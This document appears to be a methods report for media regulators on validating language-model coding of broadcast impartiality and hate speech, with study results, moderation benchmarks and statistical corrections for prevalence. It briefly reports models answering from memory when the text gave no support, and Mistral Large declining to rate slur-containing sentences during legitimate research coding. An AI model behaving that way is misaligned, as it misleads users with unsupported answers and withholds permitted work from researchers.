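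Source labels may sway people more than models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People gave the fallacious comments an average of 2.40 out of 5 when there was no author label, and 3.35 when the label said that a human had written them. The labels barely changed the ratings given by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study is a good reason to hide the outlet from human coders as well. It is weak evidence that models would ignore "GB News" at the top of a transcript, because "human" and "AI" are not political sides and the researchers deliberately chose neutral topics.

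Names can also mislead a model when a transcript says too little about a person. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three recent models short texts about people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures. When a text stated a job or country that contradicted the famous person's, all three models followed the text. When the text gave no such information, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that they could not tell, while GPT-5.6 Luna often answered from memory. It gave the famous person's occupation 17 per cent of the time, and never for an invented name. When one text said only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, the model coded the occupation as entertainment.

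Nearly 99 per cent of these unsupported codes were true of the celebrity, so a check against public records would have passed them. Politicians were among the figures most affected. A broadcast transcript might introduce a guest by name and never mention the guest's party. A model that supplies the party from memory could decide that an opposing view was present because a well-known opponent was in the studio, even if that guest never expressed the view.

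The instructions made this worse. A warning that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place raised the rate for occupations by 8.7 points, and a bonus for choosing a definite category raised it by 12.4 points. An agency that wants fewer codes of 9 (insufficient context) should therefore not say so in the prompt.

Replacing the names with a neutral marker removed the effect completely. So did adding a sentence reminding the model that the person might only share a famous person's name, although that sentence made GPT-5.6 Luna worse at coding gender even when the text made the gender clear. Hiding names can make impartiality harder to code, because a coder may need to know that the presenter is an MP. The agency can run each item with and without names and have a person review those where the two answers differ. Wang and Song tried a version of this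 check that took the masked answer whenever the two differed, and GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose from 96.5 to 99.9 per cent.

A model may recognise a political side from its vocabulary even when names are hidden. Törnberg found that GPT-4 could usually identify an American politician's party from a single tweet. Masking and swapping therefore test different things, and a model should pass both.

### Separate bad news from slanted news

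Many measures of bias rate how favourable or sympathetic coverage is to each side. In a hypothetical war between Northland and Southland, one station carries 90 reports of deaths in Northland and 30 of deaths in Southland, all in the same terms. A model that adds up sympathy will find three quarters of it going to Northland, though the station may be reporting accurately on a war in which more people died there. Another station carries 60 reports on each side but says that Southlanders were "murdered" and Northlanders "lost their lives". Its total may look balanced even though its wording is slanted.

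The remedy is to code the event and the framing separately. The event codes record who did what to whom and how many people died. The framing codes record whether the report names the attacker, which verbs it uses, and whether the reporter adopts one side's description. The agency then compares the framing of similar events. To judge whether 90 reports against 30 was a fair selection, the agency also needs a record of events from outside the broadcaster. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), a tool that uses language models to track American news, similarly separates its measure of which subjects an outlet covers from its measures of the articles' tone and political lean.

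Two edits show whether a model responds to a report's wording or to the facts it describes. If the agency replaces neutral verbs with loaded ones and keeps the facts the same, the framing code should change. If it raises the number of dead from 3 to 300 and keeps the rest of the wording, the framing code should stay the same.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) offers some evidence that an article's tone affects the political code a model gives it. The study used 1,265 news articles that experts at AllSides, an American company that rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. Further training on such labels raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 against the experts from 0.50 to 0.72. Of the versions tested, the further-trained one also gave labels that depended most clearly on whether an article was positive or negative about its subject. For example, warmer coverage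 of social issues such as immigration and abortion moved its label to the left. The experts' labels showed no reliable effect of this kind.

The effects were small, mostly about two hundredths of the distance between "left" and "centre". Among 335 articles on foreign affairs, a moderate change in tone moved the label by about a tenth of that distance. Chatterjee used another model to measure tone in existing articles rather than editing the tone, so something else about the articles could explain the link. The experts showed no clear effect, but that doesn't establish that they differ from the model. Still, the version that agreed best with people had the most visible dependence on tone, and this could not be detected from its F1.

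### Try programmes whose status nobody disputes

Impartiality is a contested construct, but few people would dispute that a party election broadcast is one-sided by design and a well-chaired leaders' debate is not. An agency can mix a few dozen of each into a batch, with titles and announcements removed, and check whether the model separates them. The model should at least pass this test, but passing is little evidence that it codes less clear-cut programmes correctly.

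The agency has to check that the agreed status concerns the same question as the coding. In October 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Ofcom found that the BBC documentary *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone* had materially misled viewers by leaving something out. The BBC had apologised, so few people would dispute the result. But the case would be useless as a test of impartiality coding, because the finding was about misleading the audience and a model could not detect the omission from the transcript.

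### Find out which definition the model applied

A model's stated reasons can show where it misreads the codebook. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (2023) had a model explain its codes for tweets by Donald Trump. Some explanations showed that it was reading the codebook too loosely, and others too strictly. In one case, it gave a reason related to border security for not applying the immigration code. The explanations also revealed some human mistakes, where the model and one coder were right and the other coder was wrong.

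An agency can sort the reasons attached to a hundred impartiality codes by the test each one applies. If 30 mention unequal speaking time, the model is using a definition that Ofcom has rejected. But a plausible reason doesn't show that the code is right.

Changing the definition gives firmer evidence. The agency runs the same items under the correct rule and then under a deliberately wrong one, such as "Code 1 if the parties' speaking times differ by more than a tenth". If the model is following the definition, many codes should change. If almost none do, the model is probably using its own idea of bias instead of either definition. Pita describes a similar experiment on ordinary language tasks, in which researchers replaced the labels on a prompt's worked examples with random ones. Performance fell by at most 5 per cent across twelve set-ups, so the models had evidently not been learning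 the categories from the examples.

### The Asserson report

Asserson's report on the BBC's Gaza coverage came out in September 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post's *BBC breaches its own editorial guidelines 1,500 times over Israel-Hamas War*, about 20 lawyers and 20 data scientists used AI to analyse nine million words of BBC output from the four months beginning 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel. The output came from television, radio, online news, podcasts and social media. They counted 1,553 breaches of the BBC's editorial guidelines, under headings that included impartiality, accuracy, editorial values and the public interest.

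The report combines findings of guideline breaches, sympathy ratings and word counts. Deciding whether coverage breached a guideline is the sort of judgement lawyers are trained to make. For the sympathy analysis, both people and ChatGPT rated how far coverage invites sympathy for each side. The Jewish Chronicle gives the result for the BBC's English-language web articles as 62 to 66 per cent in the Palestinians' favour, close to twice the figure for Israelis. The team also counted 283 links between Israel and "genocide" and 127 between Israel and "war crimes", against 19 and 30 for Hamas.

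The Times of Israel reported that the BBC had "serious questions" about the methodology and said nobody could assess its coverage by counting words "divorced from context". That is a fair objection to the word counts, and it would apply equally to the BBC's own later plan to count words and types of contributor. It applies less to the sympathy ratings, which depend on reading whole passages.

The fullest critique came from Des Freedman, a co-founder of the Media Reform Coalition, which campaigns on media ownership and standards. In *BBC, bias and Gaza*, Freedman (2024) quotes the report's description of ChatGPT as an "unbiased proxy" for a casual news audience with no opinion on the conflict. Freedman replies that the people asking the questions have opinions, and that the model learned from news organisations with a stake in the story. Freedman also notes that the team included no media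 researchers or journalists, and argues that more sympathy for Palestinians was to be expected because the daily news for almost the whole period was of Israeli attacks on Gaza.

Freedman is as partisan in this argument as Asserson, and the point about events needs testing as much as the claim of bias does. Asserson defends the work by citing ChatGPT's neutrality and the scale of the work, which he called "gargantuan" in the Jewish Chronicle, and by adding that the BBC has stricter obligations than other broadcasters. Scale does not help if the score measures the wrong thing, and stricter obligations do not help because the guidelines the team applied do not require equal sympathy.

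The tests above would narrow the dispute.

- **Swapping the sides.** The team could take reports of civilian deaths, exchange the nationalities and places, and score them again. If the ratings followed the victims whichever side they were on, ChatGPT would be responding to suffering. If they fell when the victims became Israeli, the model itself would be biased, and the 62 to 66 per cent would partly reflect that. Widely reported events would be hard to disguise, so small incidents would work better.
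- **Hiding the source.** Germani and Spitale's small shifts on Gaza suggest that source labels would not have moved the ratings far. But they varied the author's nationality, not the outlet, and used other models.
- **Separating events from framing.** This is where the method looks weakest. South Africa brought its genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice within the period, and accurate reports of it had to put the two words together. Comparing the BBC with other broadcasters on the same events would help, although they might all share a slant.
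- **Using agreed cases.** Freedman disputes the finding that *Newsnight* carried no programme favourable to Israel, and cites an edition of 13 October 2023 featuring Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's defence minister and an Israeli general. An interview can be hostile, so the guest list does not settle it. People outside the dispute could rate that edition without knowing ChatGPT's score.
- **Checking the definition.** Asserson's team used ChatGPT to stand in for a casual viewer's reaction. A viewer's sympathy and a broadcaster's due impartiality are different constructs, and a perfectly accurate measure of the first would not establish a breach of the second.

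Counts from the other side have the same weakness. Freedman cites researchers from the Glasgow University Media Group, who found that in the war's first four weeks BBC journalists used "murder" and similar terms 52 times for Israeli deaths and never for Palestinian ones. The Centre for Media Monitoring found that more than 70 per cent of uses of words such as "atrocities" and "massacre" referred to Israeli victims. These figures could be as accurate as Asserson's and still suggest the opposite bias. Gunmen killed most of the Israelis at close range, while most of the Palestinians died in bombardment, so part of the difference in wording may reflect how people were killed. To find out how much, a researcher would have to compare the words used for similar killings.

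The individual breaches are easier to assess than the percentages. When a lawyer has quoted a passage and named the guideline it allegedly breaches, the BBC can respond and a third party can decide, whether a person or a model found the passage.

### What Cardiff University codes instead

Researchers at Cardiff University, among them Stephen Cushion and Justin Lewis, have studied the impartiality of British broadcasting for many years without giving programmes an overall score. They did several studies for the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body, including one on the BBC's reporting of the devolved nations and another on its use of statistics. Trained coders work through a sample of bulletins and record observable features: how long an item lasts, who appears as a source and from which party, and whether a journalist challenges a politician's claims. A second coder normally recodes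 part of the sample so that the researchers can report how well the coders agree.

These indicators are much easier to validate than a rating of bias. A coder can time airtime with a stopwatch, and can usually tell from a caption or introduction who a source is and whom they represent. Neither answer should change if the coder dislikes the party. Anyone who doubts a figure can check it by watching the bulletin again, which isn't possible for a sympathy rating of 64 per cent.

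People can also inspect the argument that links an indicator to impartiality. Suppose reporters challenge 12 of 30 claims by government politicians and 3 of 30 by the opposition. A critic can call this biased, the broadcaster can answer that more of the government's claims were false, and somebody can check the claims. The report on Gaza provoked a similar dispute about interviewees. Asserson complained that the Palestinians the BBC interviewed were mostly civilians, while far more of the Israelis were officials. He thought this favoured the Palestinians, because civilians attract sympathy. Freedman agreed with the count but replied that scholars usually associate official sources with authority and power.

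A language model could also record Cardiff's indicators, and the tests for it would be simpler. Challenge is the hardest indicator to code. "Are you sure about that?" could be a challenge or a courtesy, and a reporter may contradict a minister ten minutes later in a different item. The codebook needs rules for both cases, and an agency should expect lower agreement on challenge than on airtime from both people and models.

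## Harm and hate speech: how models compare with people and with each other

For years, platforms have used software to find hate speech, so researchers have tested models on it far more often than on impartiality. Several companies also sell systems that do this, so researchers can give them all the same text and see whether they agree.

### Seven systems, the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems using more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Two were moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, which return a score for each kind of prohibited content in a text. Four were general-purpose models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, which were asked to rate each text for hate speech from 1 to 10. The last was Google's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is.

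A program assembled each hateful sentence from "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society", and an optional ending chosen from 70, ranging from vague calls to act to demands for extermination. This produced 958,500 sentences, or 7,668 about each group. (The paper counts 55 hostile phrases, but its totals imply 54.) The researchers added 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones. The phrases were the same for every group, so any difference in one system's scores between two groups comes from the group's name.

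On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The table shows the averages for two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | not given |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
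| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

Comparing systems within a column probably overstates their disagreement. A general-purpose model's 5 out of 10 rates how hateful a text is, while an endpoint's 0.94 is its confidence that the text is prohibited. Two systems could flag the same sentence and still give it very different scores.

Comparing groups within a row is safer. OpenAI's endpoint scored the same insults almost twice as high when they were about Christians as when they were about "woke people". This may reflect policy rather than error. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of hate, which lists religion as a protected characteristic, and "woke people" don't obviously fit anything on that list.

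Scores varied least across the seven systems for groups defined by sexual orientation, gender or race, and most for those defined by education, class or an interest such as animal rights. But the systems also differed on some racial groups. Insults about Asians averaged 0.627 on one system and 0.999 on another. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across systems was above 0.2.

The systems disagree, but the study has no human codes, so it can't show which of them is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, the researchers are now comparing the results with human perceptions. Some of the sentences would not be hate speech under most rules, since the lists of groups and phrases include "Boomers" and "are too sensitive". A high average may therefore reflect overflagging as much as success in catching hate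 speech.

### Models that receive the written policy

The general-purpose models in that study had no definition to apply. Researchers have since tested models that receive the written policy along with each post. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small model for this purpose. Policies for frontline moderators should suit a model because, as the paper notes, they are generally black-and-white codes that leave little to personal judgement.

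In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and use to label text under a policy they supply. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3 per cent on an internal test, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 32.5 per cent for the model OpenAI adapted to make it.

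The 46.3 per cent score understates accuracy on individual policies, because each text came with several policies and a model earned credit only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. If there were five policies and errors were unrelated, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each would score about 47 per cent. OpenAI does not give the number of policies or a human moderator's score on the same texts, so the test ranks the models but does not show whether any of them is good enough.

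The larger model scored slightly higher than GPT-5 Thinking on OpenAI's public 2022 moderation data, with an F1 of 0.83, and slightly lower on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, with an F1 of 0.79. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models where the subject is nuanced, examples are scarce and quality matters more than speed. These conditions fit a broadcasting regulator quite well.

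*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used more human coding. It tested 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, in four sets of 1,000. Two of the researchers coded every post under Bluesky's policy, with a kappa of 0.81, and a third settled the disagreements. Four current models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, were then given each post with about 3,000 words of policy. The fourth set came from verified organisations, and neither the coders nor the models found a violation in it. The table covers the other three sets and includes the F1 that a program would get by flagging every post.

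| Posts | Breaches, according to the coders | F1 from flagging everything | F1 of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.05 | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Already labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Unlabelled, but similar to labelled posts | 34.6% | 0.51 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

The 0.92 on the labelled posts is the highest score in the table but the least informative, because flagging every post would score almost as high. The third row, which covers posts close to the boundary, is better evidence of skill. On those posts, the models found 84 to 88 per cent of the breaches, and 20 to 28 per cent of their flags were wrong. On random posts, 45 per cent of Gemini 3.5's flags and 69 per cent of GPT-5.6's were wrong, but all figures for that set are rough because only about 27 of its 1,000 posts were breaches.

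Most of Bluesky's labels concern nudity, pornography, self-harm and graphic images. Only three, for rudeness, intolerance and threats, cover what people usually mean by hate or abuse, so the overall scores are a weak guide to how the models handle hate speech.

Models that received only the names and descriptions of the labels flagged far too much content. Adding the policy's detailed rules on scope and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to a quarter.

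Llama Guard and Shieldstral, both built for safety work, did worse than the general-purpose models they came from. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, flagged 15 per cent of the posts from verified organisations. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, it flagged 4.5 per cent, still more than twice the rate of the ordinary Llama 4. Shieldstral, which its makers trained to accept different policies, flagged 34 per cent of random posts. A regulator should therefore not assume that a moderation model will outperform a general-purpose one. OpenAI's adapted model did outperform the model it came from, even on ToxicChat, whose labels are not OpenAI's, but the prompts used OpenAI's own policies.

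### Borderline posts

Majumdar and colleagues examined posts that two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had coded differently. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision. Their kappa was 0.27, compared with 0.81 for the original coding. When one model had coded a post as rude and the other as safe, the two researchers agreed on the better decision only 40 per cent of the time.

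In these cases, Gemma 4 tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 tended to cite the exceptions to it. Gemma 4 labeled a crude sexual insult aimed at both Christ and the reader "intolerance" because of its target, and Qwen 3.5 labeled it "rude" because of its language. One researcher accepted both labels and the other preferred Gemma 4's. Neither model had misread the post, and the policy did not specify whether target or language should take priority.

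Human moderators disagree about some cases too. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disputes among Reddit moderators, finds that these contested cases are harder for models than straightforward ones.

Few studies score people and models against the same answer key. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) does, using a key set by policy specialists, and reports a model's accuracy within about 3.2 per cent of human reviewers' and its F1 within about 0.5 per cent. It also found that a majority of three reviewers gave measurably different results from a single reviewer, so whether a model matches human review depends on how many reviewers the agency would otherwise have used for each item.

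### Typical errors

Models often mistake ordinary abuse for hate. Tonneau and colleagues applied Twitter's rule, which prohibited attacks on protected groups such as races and religions, but not insults such as calling a referee an idiot. Of the half per cent of tweets that the best classifiers scored as most hateful, 38 per cent were offensive but not hateful. GPT-5.1 caught most hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many that weren't hateful, although it was prompted not to flag general profanity.

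Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent models from Chinese companies on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test statements with agreed labels. All four gave the wrong answer on 26 statements, and 24 of these abused an individual or an unprotected target, as in "You are human garbage." The models would have been right about those 24 under a rule against abuse in general.

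Models can wrongly flag quoted hate speech even when they identify it as a quotation. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the four models, flagged 27 of the 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned that the words were quoted but still cited them as a problem. A radio reporter who reads out an abusive leaflet could be flagged for the same reason.

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang tested models on such uses with 300 posts from a corpus that *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) introduced. At least five members of the relevant community had coded each post, assuming that its author was also a member. Four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective coded the same posts. Their kappas with the community's majority code ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and nearly all were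 below zero for the n-word. WildGuard, a system designed to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post.

Google's ShieldGemma did better when the researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed use is allowed, with its F1 rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But the improvement was smaller than this suggests, because the model also became more lenient towards derogatory posts. The probability it gave to a breach fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Most of the systems in this test date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Like human moderators, they will still lack information about who wrote a post unless the agency provides it.

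Systems also differ in whether they score a slur as hateful in itself. When Fasching and Lelkes put anti-Black slurs into sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people", average hate speech scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.018 to 0.142 for OpenAI's endpoint.

There is less evidence about sarcasm in hate speech. Haman's tests showed that small models miss sarcasm, but the test posts mocked academic research. A sneer such as "How lovely, another family of them on our street" contains no hostile word, so a coder has to infer the hostility. Models can also detect sarcasm that people don't. Wang and Song had the same four models classify film reviews that people had edited from negative to positive. All four still classified 83 of the edited reviews as negative, and their explanations cited leftover sarcasm or negativity.

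Models can code the same message differently when its dialect changes. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added markers of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that hate labels flipped, more often for some ethnicities than others. Larger models' labels flipped less. The study's 2024 preprint attributes the flips partly to the models' poor handling of dialects. An agency can't solve the problem by hiding every sign of the speaker's identity, because it needs that information to recognise a reclaimed slur.

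Classifiers do worse in languages with little training data. Tonneau and colleagues measured how well the best available classifier for each language ranked hateful tweets above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.31 for French and 0.28 for Spanish, but 0.08 for Arabic and Indonesian and 0.02 for Turkish. Yet the human coders agreed most on Turkish (kappa 0.65) and least on Spanish (0.36). The concept of hate speech was evidently no harder to apply in Turkish, so the low score must be due mainly to the classifier.

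Some models refuse to code certain content. Mistral Large, for example, often declined to rate sentences that contained slurs, according to Fasching and Lelkes. The resulting gaps fall on some of the worst content, so they are not random. The agency should treat refusals like codes of 9 for insufficient context, counting them separately instead of storing them as 0s and sending those posts to people.

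### Error rates by target group

Error rates are hard to compare between groups because people write different things about different groups. Wang and Song avoided this problem by using 421 HateCheck templates in which only the name of the group changes. The seven groups are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points. Hy4 cleared "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but flagged the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Its explanations showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates it missed for women.

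GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. But eight of the 13 wrongly flagged statements about Black people used reclaimed slurs, which the test set contains only for some groups. On otherwise identical sentences, the excess false-positive rate for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The model may not treat mentions of Black people very differently, but Black users who reclaim a slur would still have their posts flagged.

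The figures that Fasching and Lelkes call false positive rates are average scores for positive sentences. For sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. They also report that Mistral's endpoint scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03 or less. Mistral's high score is not clearly an error, because many hate policies forbid praise of hateful organisations.

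### Do models apply a rule more evenly than people?

One argument for model coding is that people get tired and disagree with each other, while a model applies the written rule to every post in the same way. The claim about people has some support. Tonneau and colleagues cite a report that platform moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day, which leaves less than a minute for each. Their own trained coders reached a kappa of only 0.50 when they sorted tweets into hateful, merely offensive and neutral. None of the studies here followed the same moderator through a shift, so they can't show how much of the variation comes from tiredness.

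Models are more repeatable than people. Fasching and Lelkes ran ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, ten times each, and every general-purpose model's repeated labels agreed at an alpha above 0.9. In the Bluesky study, 95 to 96 per cent of a model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed how much of the policy it received. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions on unchanged content. Both findings could be true, because most posts are far from the line between allowed and prohibited content, and a new wording would change the decisions on the few near it.

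Repeatable coding can still be uneven between groups. Hy4 repeatedly cleared the same kinds of insult when the target was a woman. A model would make the same mistake in every post of that kind, whereas a tired moderator's mistakes are more likely to be spread across all groups.

A written definition did not fix this. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's gap for women only fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be chance. Its gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's stated reasons included this omission. HateCheck counts these as errors, although a lawyer might well read the definition the same way. An agency needs to test every characteristic on its list separately, since Hy4 partly disregarded the listing of sex but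 treated immigration status as unprotected because it was not listed.

Even if each model applies a rule evenly, regulators that use different models can reach different decisions. Chance and Chang argue that whether a post with reclaimed language stays up depends on which vendor the platform uses. The same would apply to broadcasters in two countries with identical rules but different software.

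*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects more broadly that moderation requires deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values, which a prompt can't supply. This matters most for borderline posts, such as the rude ones on Bluesky, where the policy leaves a choice open. Applying such a policy consistently would just repeat one unexplained choice.

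### Which categories have a stable reference

Tonneau and colleagues had the same coders label several categories, so their figures show in which categories people agree well enough for their labels to serve as a reference. The table gives average kappas for eight languages and for English tweets from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya.

| What the coders had to decide | Eight languages | Four countries |
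|---|---|---|
| Whether a tweet contained adult content | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Whether a hateful tweet was violent | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Whether a tweet was hateful, merely offensive or neutral | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Whether a tweet was a scam | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Adult content has the most stable reference, but agreement in the Nigerian sample was only 0.34, so an agency should check agreement in its own audience before relying on it. The reference for explicit calls for violence is probably stable enough too, but the figures for violence cover only tweets that coders had already found hateful, and some are based on about a hundred tweets.

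The line between hateful and merely offensive posts is less stable, so an agency most needs separate accuracy figures for unanimous and disputed posts for this distinction.

The coders' labels are a poor reference for scams. The coders agreed on more than 97 per cent of tweets, but mainly because scams are so rare. The text often doesn't show whether an offer is genuine, so checking who made the offer may help more than improving the codebook.

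There is no stable reference for a model to match on rudeness, or on slurs that a group may have reclaimed. An agency could ask a panel drawn from the people concerned and report how its members divided. A model's agreement with that panel would show whose judgement the model resembles, but would not be enough to justify a fine.

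## Correct the counts before reporting how common breaches are

Regulators often need a total as well as a list of suspect items, for example, to report how many of last year's programmes broke a rule or whether one platform carries more hate speech than another. The share of items that the model flagged is the easiest figure to publish, but it can be ten times the share actually in breach, even for a model that agrees fairly well with people.

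### Most flags are false when breaches are rare

Suppose the regulator runs the model from the 1,000-item example on 100,000 items, of which 500 are breaches. The base rate, the share of all items in breach, is now 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The model's recall is still 70 per cent, and its false positive rate, the share of acceptable items it wrongly flags, is still 4.7 per cent.

The model finds 350 of the 500 breaches. It also wrongly flags 4.7 per cent of the other 99,500 items, or about 4,710. Of its roughly 5,060 flags, 7 per cent are breaches. The table keeps the model's error rates fixed and changes only the number of breaches, so there are now far more acceptable items it could wrongly flag for every breach it could find.

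| Breaches among 100,000 items | Items flagged | Share of flags that are breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 17,790 | 79% |
| 5,000 | 8,000 | 44% |
| 500 | 5,060 | 7% |
| 50 | 4,770 | 0.7% |

The last two rows show why the flagged share is also a poor guide to trends. If broadcasters cut their breaches by 90 per cent, the number of flags would fall by only 6 per cent. When breaches are very common, the model flags too few items rather than too many, because its misses outnumber its false flags.

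Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how the image-sharing platform Pinterest makes such estimates every day. They point out that low recall has only a limited effect on a count. A model that misses 30 per cent of breaches lowers the total by at most 30 per cent, whereas false flags can multiply it many times over. If one item in 1,000 is in breach, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of the flags false. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

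### Correct the total from known error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the classical correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. The flagged share has two parts, the breaches the model finds and the acceptable items it wrongly flags:

flagged share = recall × breach share + false positive rate × (1 − breach share)

Solving for the breach share gives:

breach share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

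In the example, this is (5.06 − 4.74) / (70 − 4.74) = 0.5 per cent, which is correct.

The answer is correct because the calculation used the exact error rates, but in practice the regulator has only estimates. The 4.7 per cent false-flag rate comes from 45 mistakes on 950 items, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.6 to 6.3 per cent. At 3.6 per cent, the corrected breach share would be about 2.2 per cent, or 2,200 breaches. At 6.3 per cent, the expected number of false flags exceeds the total number of flags, and the formula gives a negative number. The regulator therefore can't tell whether there were 2,200 breaches or none.

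*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that a negative result is meaningless as a prevalence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, replaces negative estimates with zero. The model's false positive rate of 3.2 per cent came from three mistakes on 94 pairs. A regulator that also replaces negative estimates with zero should explain that zero means "too few for this model to detect", because readers will otherwise think there were no breaches.

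The formula also fails when the model flags nothing. In one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automatic judges that check AI agents handling transactions, the judge raised no flags. The study concludes that no reweighting can recover the true rate from such a result, and that a flag rate near zero is weak evidence of how common problems are.

The correction works well when the error rates are tiny, as in *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026). Texas doesn't record pregnancy in its crash data, so Rafe and Das ran a keyword-style search for mentions of it in 5,018,079 police narratives. The search flagged 6,840, and a model that returns probabilities instead of text confirmed 5,333 of these. The model also read 499,306 of the unflagged narratives to estimate how many the search had missed. People then coded a sample without seeing the model's answers. Measured against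 their codes, the model's recall was 99.9 per cent and its false positive rate was close to zero. The corrected total was 5,467 crashes, with an interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

Judging whether an officer mentioned a pregnancy is much easier than judging whether a programme was duly impartial. Even so, if the model had read the whole file and wrongly flagged one narrative in 1,000, it would have added about 5,000 false cases, nearly doubling the count. Rafe and Das also stress that their total covers only the pregnant drivers whom officers recorded, and they estimate that these are no more than 3.1 per cent of the pregnant drivers expected in crashes. Similarly, a regulator's corrected total covers only the breaches that its coders could recognise from the transcripts under its codebook.

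### Use a random sample to measure the difference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) offers a method that doesn't need separate estimates of recall and the false positive rate. People code a random sample of the items, and the model codes all of them. The regulator starts with the share of all items that the model flagged, then adds the share of the sample that people flagged minus the share of the sample that the model flagged.

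Suppose people and the model both code 2,000 of the 100,000 items. The model flags 101, people flag 10, and both flag 7 of the same items.

- The model's share across all 100,000 items is 5.06 per cent.
- In the sample, people flagged 0.50 per cent and the model 5.05 per cent, a difference of −4.55 points.
- The estimate is 5.06 − 4.55 = 0.51 per cent, or about 510 breaches.

The method is a version of the difference estimator, long used in survey statistics. It makes no assumption about why the model errs, and a biased model does not bias the result. Halterman and Keith recommend it to social scientists as a compromise between coding everything by hand and trusting the model. In their example, the analyst spends $10 on the model and a day coding a random sample.

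*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar correction called design-based supervised learning. It divides each difference between the human code and the model's by the item's chance of entering the sample. Here that chance is 2 per cent, so each difference counts 50 times, and the total is 5,063 + 50 × (10 − 101) = 513, the same answer as before. The division lets a regulator sample some kinds of item more heavily than others. The method also covers regressions, such as whether breaches are more common late at night. In its full form, a second program learns from the sample to predict the human code, and its prediction replaces the model's raw code.

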